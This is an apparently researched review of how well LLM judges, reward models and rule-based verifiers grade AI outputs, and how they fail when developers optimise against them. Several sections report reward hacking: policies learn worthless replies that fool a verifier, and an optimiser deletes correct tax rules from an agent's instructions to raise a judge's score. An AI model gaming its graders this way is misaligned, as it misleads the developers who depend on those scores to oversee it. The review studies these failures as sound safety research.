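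Scores for whole answers are much less consistent. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two people's scores for an answer to a business case were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and the automated grader's score was that close to a person's 40% of the time. The grader's scores were also 6.4 points higher on average. Random disagreement between people cannot explain such a consistent difference, but the people might have been too strict.

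### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on business problems with no single right answer. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about finance, marketing, product management and general business, based on cases they had worked on in Europe. Six models answered, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Two experts graded each answer on a five-part rubric and a checklist, and ranked the six answers to each question. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

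The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two experts had a tau of 0.34, meaning they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. DeepSeek v4-Pro, the only LLM judge tested, had a tau of 0.47 with individual experts, or about 73% of pairs. It also agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other when the rankings came from the rubric or the checklist.

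Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the judge represents experts better than another expert would, and point out that the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the five-point rubric, the experts' averages ranged from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Fable 5, while the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. Exaggerating the differences does not by itself raise tau, however, because tau depends only on how the scores are ordered.

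A judge can beat the agreement between experts just by being consistent. The models' average ranks in the study imply that a judge that put the models in the same overall order every time, without reading the answers, would have a tau of about 0.40 with individual experts. This is already above the 0.34 between experts. Nobody would know the right order before the experts had graded the answers, but the calculation shows that most of the judge's 0.47 could come from telling strong models from weak ones, which takes much less skill than assessing each answer. This advantage disappears in best-of-N sampling, because all the answers come from the same model.

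The judge also scored stronger models higher relative to the experts. Its average rubric score was 0.40 points above theirs for Fable 5 and 0.32 below for Mistral Large. Strong models' errors may be harder to see, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, or the judge may use the ends of the scale more than people do.

### Creative writing

Writing quality cannot be checked against a record or professional standard, so writing benchmarks use human preferences as labels. In tests of general chat, the weaker output often contains factual mistakes or ignores the request, so a judge can pick the better one without recognising good prose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to remove these cues. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. Automatic filters removed texts with factual inconsistencies,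 serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect.

The benchmark tested seven reward models. Four give a score directly, and three write out their reasoning first.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
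| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models that score directly averaged 52.7%, and 14 LLM judges, including Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9%. The 52.7% figure is somewhat uncertain because the English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma match in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

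*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging writing may require explicit reasoning, and reports 81.8% accuracy for reasoning reward models. But that is the English score of just one of the three models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three average about 65% over both languages, and the other two are not clearly better than RM-Mistral-7B. LLM judges that reason at length also did no better than those that don't. Something other than reasoning, such as its training data, may explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's success.

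*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences, found the opposite pattern. A leading model that scores directly did slightly better on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning tasks (65.9%), while a judge that writes out its assessment did worse on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning (65.7%). The writing samples were the longest in the benchmark, and *RMGAP* suggests that their varied wording and formatting may have distracted judges that write out assessments. It is therefore still unclear which type of judge assesses prose better.

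The labels in WritingPreferenceBench contain a pattern that most judges miss, so noise alone doesn't explain why so many score close to 50%. WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first condition is weak, since two of three people must agree whenever nobody calls a tie. But if a share f of the labels were random, no judge could be expected to score above 1 − f/2. The 81.8% score therefore implies that at most about 36% of the English labels are random.

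Literary quality alone may not explain that pattern. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so length could have helped a judge tell them apart despite the attempt to match it.

Scores for single genres are much less reliable. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play, which *Beyond Correctness* treats as a sign of severe instability. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably had only 11 pairs, and a score of 18.2% would mean AceMath judged two of them correctly.

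Other benchmarks avoid paying annotators, but their labels are noisy in a different way. LitBench, for example, uses Reddit upvotes to measure quality. Upvotes come from many more readers, but they can also depend on when a story appeared and how many people saw it.

### People and judges struggle with different cases

If judges disagreed with people only because some cases are contested, judges and people should struggle with the same cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 open-weight LLM judges rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (whether the article supports what the summary claims).

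The researchers fitted a statistical model separately to the people's ratings and to the judges' ratings. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one rating rather than the next one down:

log(P(higher rating) / P(lower rating)) = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − threshold for the higher rating

The model gives an expected rating for every rater, summary and dimension. Cong and colleagues call a case hard if the actual ratings are, on average, far from the expected ones. If the expected rating is 4 for each of two raters and they give 2 and 5, the average distance is 1.5. A poor summary is not hard in this sense if every rater gives it the expected low rating.

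People and judges partly agreed about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but barely agreed about which cases were hard (0.15). When only the three expert raters and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters were included, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

Judges and people also had trouble with different dimensions. Counting a rating as hard if its difficulty was above the group's median, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for judges and 57% for people. Checking consistency means comparing each claim with the article, so the judges' trouble with it looks like a weakness of their own. Coherence depends more on taste, and people may apply different standards to it.

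The low correlation for hardness is weaker evidence than it looks. Each case had only three to eight human ratings, so the measure of hardness is noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so frontier models might do poorly on fewer of the consistency ratings. The difference between dimensions is more convincing, because it is averaged across 1,600 summaries and remained when the researchers used only the experts' ratings and the larger judges.

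Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that are easy for them but hard for judges. Given one such case and one other, a simple classifier that used features such as the summary's length and number of digits would pick the right one about 63% of the time, somewhat better than chance. This would miss some cases that need a person, because hardness measures how erratic the ratings are, not whether they are right. When judges all make the same mistake, their ratings are similar and the case looks easy.

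## Programmatic checks compared with learned preferences under optimisation

A judge's error rate on ordinary outputs can badly understate how often it errs once a developer optimises against its scores. Suppose a judge greatly overrates one output in 50. If a developer draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, about 20 of the 1,000 will be overrated, and their inflated scores put them near the top. Training repeats this effect many times. Each overrated output makes similar outputs more likely, so the judge's error rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

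Programmatic checks make mistakes too, but many of these are rejections of correct outputs, and a policy gains nothing by producing more of those.

### Drawing more answers

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem on 10% of its attempts (b = 0.1), and a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones (p = q = 0.7). Of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 70 of the 100 correct ones and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 70 of the 340 accepted answers, or 21%, are correct.

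Drawing more answers doesn't change this share, provided the judge's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether it is correct. It only makes it more likely that the judge accepts something. If the developer picks at random among the accepted answers, the setting that Iyengar analyses, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N draws is

success = (bp/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

Here a is the share of answers the judge accepts, 34% in this example. With an exact check, p and q are both 1, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − b)^N.

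| Answers drawn | Success with the judge | Success with an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% |
| 50 | 21% | 99% |

When the judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of p/(1 − q), where p is the share of right answers it accepts and q is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here that factor is about 2.3, so 70% of accepted answers are right on a problem the policy solves half the time, but most are still wrong on a problem it solves 10% of the time. For 90% of accepted answers to be right on the harder problem, a judge with the same p would have to reject more than 99% of wrong answers.

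*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap in practice. The chance that at least one answer was correct rose above 95% with enough samples, but the success rate from using a reward model or majority vote to choose an answer levelled off at around 100 samples.

When a developer keeps sampling until a judge accepts an answer, that answer is more likely to be wrong if many attempts failed first. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems on 50% of its attempts and never solves the other half, while the judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the judge accepts the first attempt, that answer is wrong about 6% of the time. If the judge rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth, the accepted answer is wrong about 95% of the time, because the policy probably can't solve a problem it has failed nine times in a row. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect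 for problems where only one of N attempts passes, and reports that the measured share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed. The effect is a particular danger when developers collect training data, since the rare passes on hard problems look like the most valuable examples.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In the filtering example, extra draws are wasteful but harmless. When a judge scores the draws and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, more draws can make the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

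The researchers used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" scores, because human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 family against each smaller model and recorded how the true score changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N sampling it is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed these curves:

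best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 draws, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 draws the gain falls to 1.16, although the small reward model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it also held in a later test with 60,000.

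Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline in true quality. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. True quality falls only if the judge makes another kind of error, such as overrating certain unusual outputs that optimisation makes common.

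Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave better results. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the true score was about the same for both. This is mildly reassuring for supervising stronger models, though the comparison covers only two sizes of a model family from 2020.

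Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs.

### How much more preference data helps

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to study how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then chose the answer they scored highest from up to 8,192.

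The theory behind the study gives a gain that grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reasoning starts from a fact about bell curves, which is that the best of m random draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons say something about at most 2M outputs, so no method can use them to do better than picking the best of those. Optimising harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

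The experiments fitted this prediction closely. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the two larger reward models. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the preference labels.

Either way, collecting more preference data is an inefficient way to make a learned judge safe to optimise against, because returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

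These results are probably optimistic. The comparisons came from the same policy that the reward models later judged, so the experiment leaves out the loss from judging a newer policy. The true scores also came from a learned judge, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that this judge shares with the small models.

### Checks, reward models and LLM judges on the same tasks

The experiments so far compare learned judges with other learned judges. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained the same policy, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, with different sources of reward, including a programmatic check. Each training run used 3,000 mathematics problems.

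The check was math-verify, a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Some runs used problems whose answers it can reliably compare, and others used problems whose answers it can't. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2. The LLM judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the team had trained to grade this policy's answers. The policy averaged 35.2% on five mathematics contests before training, and the table gives its average after training.

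| Source of reward | Reference answer | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| LLM judge | No | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| math-verify | Yes | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| LLM judge | Yes | 40.9% | 43.2% |

The rules beat the reward model and came close to the LLM judge on easy-to-check problems, but added almost nothing on hard-to-check ones. Each contest has only about 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the LLM judge's lead of more than seven points on hard-to-check problems is probably real.

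The LLM judge was four times as large as the reward model and almost 20 times as large as the policy, which explains part of that lead but not all of it. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers without extra training, the policy reached 38.8%, higher than it did with three reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge that can reason through a solution seems to have an advantage in mathematics over one that only outputs a number. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is weak at mathematics, brought the policy to only 35.7% as an LLM judge.

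The order was similar in physics, although all the training problems were in maths. The policy's physics score rose from 15.6% to 16.0% with math-verify, to 16.9% with the reward model, and to between 18.8% and 19.4% with the LLM judge.

In general chat, where no programmatic check exists, LLM judges and reward models gave much closer results. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, training with the Skywork reward model raised the policy's win rate from 37.5% to 43.0%, and training with the policy's own pairwise judgements raised it to 43.9%. On creative writing, training with another reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored slightly higher than training with the policy's own judgements (15.8% against 14.7%), but the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so the scores may partly reflect preferences that learned judges have in common.

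In nearly all of the mathematics runs where LLM judges had an advantage, the judge was at least as strong as the policy. These runs show that a good LLM judge can replace a rule-based check when a developer trains a small model, but they don't show that a judge could do so for a model stronger than itself.

### What rule-based checks get wrong

Rule-based checks in mathematics most often err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such checks on answers to 4,000 problems. When a check accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the checks accepted only 86% of correct answers. They can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. On a set of general science questions, one check accepted only 47% of correct answers.

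Rule-based checks accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger reasoning models than from weaker ones, because stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down. These checks can therefore fall behind as well, but in the opposite way from learned judges, since they reject a larger share of correct answers while still catching almost every error.

False rejections do much less damage than false acceptances when a developer can draw another answer. Take the earlier problem, which the policy solves 10% of the time. If a check rejects 22% of correct answers and every wrong one, fifty draws give a 98% chance of success, compared with 21% for the earlier judge. This assumes that the rejections are random. If the check rejects every form of the correct answer that the policy produces for a particular problem, more draws won't help, and the policy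 learns nothing from training on that problem.

Training recovers some of the loss when a learned judge rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with a small general-purpose model as the learned judge. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. On general science, where the rules miss more correct answers, the advantage was 3.6 points.

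Unit tests can also accept wrong programs, which is the more dangerous fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits the accuracy a developer can reach by sampling programs until one passes. A weak model cannot match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one, however many programs it writes. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of samples was often below 10. Extra samples are needed mostly on problems the model rarely solves, where a passing program is most likely to be wrong.

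A check of the final answer also does not test how the policy reached it. This is a problem even when the check is exact, as it is for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a policy reasons soundly on 10% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 32.5% right, and 69% of the rewarded answers are guesses.

Models can also work backwards from the options. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from questions in mathematics and engineering, and Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69% to 56%. Some drop is expected, since open questions are harder, but multiple-choice questions also worked less well for training. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without prior instruction training, averaged 25% across a range of tests after training on multiple-choice questions, compared with 32% after training on questions that asked for an expression or equation. The version trained on multiple-choice questions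 did worse even on other multiple-choice tests.

Errors in the data around a check matter too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems, mostly for contract review, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. One check required an agent's quotation to share at least half its words with a human reviewer's, so it rejected good quotations that left out boilerplate. In another case, a software bug had marked a faulty contract as compliant. Without an optimiser, the bug would have produced one wrong grade, but the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because following them lowered the score.

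### Verifiers that policies learn to exploit

A more accurate verifier is not always better for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on labelled answers, which raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. These figures cover only the difficult answers that the rules had rejected.

Training with the improved verifier produced a worse result than training with the original, 55.6% against 57.3%. After about 450 steps, the improved verifier's reward rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, used as an independent grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce worthless replies that the verifier accepted, a failure known as reward hacking.

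Aggarwal and colleagues saw a worse case with general-verifier, a published model fine-tuned to compare answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of problems. Its average score across mathematics, physics and multiple-choice tests was 13.3% before training.

| Source of reward | Mostly numerical answers | Expressions, sets and matrices |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
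| gpt-oss-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers, but for complex answers, training against general-verifier left the model worse than before. This verifier had matched human labels on 83% of a difficult test set. The set contained only answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts, so general-verifier probably matches human labels more often on ordinary answers.

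Exploitation is a likely explanation. In the study by Huang and colleagues, general-verifier had the best balance of recall and precision among the learned verifiers, but it was easy to fool. One kind of misleading reply fooled it 28.5% of the time. The same kind fooled xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning, only 1.1% of the time. A policy trained with xVerify-3B showed no sign of reward hacking.

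General-verifier did no such damage in the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, where the policy trained with it reached 37.7%. Those runs used far fewer problems and a small penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas the damaging run had no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty acts much like stopping training early. It would therefore limit how far a policy can exploit a verifier without making the verifier more robust.

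A verifier may also seem safe only because the policy is too weak to exploit it. Huang and colleagues' original small verifier caused no problems in training, yet many of their deliberate attacks fooled it. They suggest that a stronger policy would have found those weaknesses. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but specialist training could undo the benefit. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of misleading replies on average, while the version specialised in mathematics accepted 12%.

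An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing the policy's weights. In one of Wahi's systems, rewriting an agent's instructions raised an LLM judge's acceptance rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts. The optimiser had found wording that the judge favoured. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but it would have looked like a major success to anyone watching only the score.

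### From benchmark scores to training results

Accuracy on fixed answers does not guarantee a good result in training, so a developer needs to know what a judge benchmark can predict. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2. They took questions from seven benchmarks, generated 16 answers to each with Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model, and had 113 reward models choose the best one. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

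RewardBench 2 then used 17 reward models to train the same policy. Reward models that scored from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark all gave similar results, raising the policy's average on nine tests from 54% to around 60%. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had been built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts from those used to train the policy.

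Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu 3 8B SFT policy, even though both models descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a reward model from their own policy, using the recipe of a leading reward model, rather than download the leading model.

The benchmark probably predicts best-of-16 selection better than training because selection involves less optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the original policy, which still generates every answer. Training can move the policy much further, towards outputs that neither the benchmark nor the reward model's training data contained. A reward model built from the policy may start with a better representation of those outputs.

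This advice can be reconciled with the earlier finding that judges from another model family catch more of a policy's errors, because the two concern different tasks. Lu and colleagues measured whether an LLM judge accepts individual wrong answers, while Malik and colleagues measured whether a reward model's scores guide training well. A developer could follow both by training with a related reward model and evaluating the result with an unrelated judge.

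The experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues support the warning about benchmark leaders. The RewardBench 2 leader scored 78% on the benchmark's mathematics set, but it raised the Qwen policy's contest average by less than one point on hard-to-check problems. This may be partly because the leader was built on Llama rather than Qwen.

Matching the training data to the policy may matter for LLM judges too. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from three different models. The policy scored 43.4% with the judge trained on the policy's own answers, and 41.1% and 40.4% with the judges trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It scored 41.9% with a judge that had no extra training. These differences are small for tests of this size, but they are consistent with the evidence that judges need retraining as policies change.

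### Rubrics where no check exists

In fields such as fiction and health advice, developers increasingly use rubrics (lists of written criteria) to make an LLM judge's reward more precise. But a model's score on a fixed rubric can keep rising after its output stops improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

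Their alternative changes both the scoring and the rubric. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. The rubric gains a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. By the time the policy starts to exploit one criterion, the reward depends mainly on another.

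With this method the policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, it beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained with a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to LLM judges' scores. On a second writing benchmark, which scores stories individually, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 for the original model.

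The method also raised scores on HealthBench's health conversations, by 14.6% over the original model on the full set and by 25.4% on the part where physicians agreed on the criteria. It did better there than training with a separate rubric for each conversation.

The judge in these experiments was no stronger than the model it trained, so a model can improve for a while on its own judgements even without a reference answer. But the pairwise reward cannot show when the improvement stops. If one story in each pair wins, the average reward in a group is always 50%, so developers still need human readers or another independent judge to tell whether the stories are getting better or worse.

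## How far references, tools, extra reasoning and debate help a weaker judge

When a judge is weaker than the policy, a developer can give it a correct answer, the documents behind a claim, more time to reason, a way to run code, or another model's objections, but each aid helps only if it supplies what the judge lacks.

### A correct answer to compare with

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge depends on already knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect.

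The table gives each judge's kappa with the annotators. "Could answer" refers to questions the judge answered correctly when it took the test itself.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own answer as reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
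| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Judges seem to do worse on questions they cannot answer mainly because they lack the correct answer, since an expert reference restored most or all of the lost agreement on those questions. Such questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons. Writing out its own answer first did not help a judge that got the question wrong, because it then compared both answers with its own incorrect one.

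A reference has to be correct to be useful. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the researchers edited the expert references to make them wrong. Once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's own answers to these questions were correct, those answers worked nearly as well as the expert-written references (0.61 against 0.69). That check is necessary because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

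Judges do not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often stuck to what they had learned in training when the reference was replaced with a different answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges reach the right grade by overruling a false reference, but a weak judge with a mistaken belief could overrule a correct one in the same way.

Cheap judges can match frontier judges at grading olympiad proofs when given a reference solution. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using IMO-GradingBench, the 1,000 human-graded solutions on which judges without references had done poorly. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and the table shows how often its pass-or-fail verdict matched the human grade.

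| Judge | 200 proofs | All 1,000 proofs | Cost per 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% | 84.2% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 87.3% | $0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 80.1% | $0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | – | $7.07 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 65.9% | $0 |

Grayzel could afford to run the frontier judges on only 200 proofs. The 87.5% for gpt-oss-120B was the best of four runs, but their average of 85.1% was still level with Opus. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, where judges had no reference, smaller models trailed frontier models by up to about 10%. The two studies used different proofs, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a reference closes much of the gap between weaker and stronger judges.

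The proofs come from a 2025 benchmark, so most of these judges were newer than the models they graded. The study shows that a reference can make up for using a cheaper judge, but it does not test whether a reference would let that judge catch a 2026 frontier model's errors.

An unsolved problem has no reference answer unless another model supplies one and someone can verify it, but verifying answers is the task the judge needed help with.

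### The source behind a claim

A reference can make a judge worse when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was shown. In one test, the judge looked for errors in news summaries, with or without the original article and a good human-written summary. In another, it checked answers to questions with a single correct answer. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy.

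| Extra material | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | 90.3% |

Two good summaries of an article can pick out different facts. A judge that compares a summary with a reference summary may therefore treat a true sentence as an error because the reference left that fact out. Giving the judge the reference as well as the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors from 31% to 70%.

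Access to the source mattered more than the strength of the judge. On 1,100 claims from eleven datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The low scores without the document are unsurprising, since a claim counted as correct only if the document supported it. With the document, all three scored within two points of one another, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, which is encouraging for weaker judges.

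As a judge, Gemini found 98% as many errors with only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as it did with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Supplying a document that belonged to another answer was worse than supplying none, raising false alarms from about 12 to 21 per error-free answer.

Even the right source raised balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points on dialogue and 1.1 points on summaries of long documents. The judge also can't tell from a source whether that source is correct, and it may have no source to check a policy's new argument or discovery against.

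Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make a policy's work worse. In a test of instruction following, the policies' first answers met 84% of the constraints. Revising with comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered the share to 70%. When the policies were only told to revise, their answers met 87%, and when a program gave them an exact list of failures, they met 90%. Most real judges see the user's request, but a judge that saw the request without the constraints did almost as much damage. This could happen when the constraints are in a system prompt that nobody passes to the judge.

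### More time to reason

Small judges improve a great deal when they reason before giving a verdict on tasks where they already know enough. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning switched on and off. They also gave the non-reasoning judges other help, including a rubric for each type of task.

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
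|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, direct verdict | 64% | 45% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning first | 83% | 47% | 48% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, direct verdict | 95% | 60% | 84% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 96% | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, rubric | 93% | 69% | 95% | 79% |

For the 4-billion-parameter judge, reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Seven worked examples of good judging raised it by only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation. Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers and to irrelevant remarks, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer.

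Safety was the exception. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A judge that hasn't been told a developer's policy cannot work it out by thinking longer. The smallest judge gained almost nothing on difficult chat or safety, where it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

RewardBench is old and fairly easy, and these judges are very small by 2026 standards. Larger judges vary in how much they benefit from extra reasoning. In Grayzel's study, raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort increased its agreement with human graders from 72% to 84% on a set of olympiad proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its default, but its agreement stayed at 84.0%.

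Longer reasoning also does not remove the decline in error detection that Zhou and colleagues found as policies improve.

### Tools

Tools can supply evidence that reasoning cannot, such as the output of a program or the current state of a database. Among 34 tool-using judges, You et al. found that the most common uses of tools were running code and searching for information. They also compared judges that carry out explicit checks with judges that only reason, mostly using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

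| Judge | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Reasons and runs code | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds checks to a reward model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
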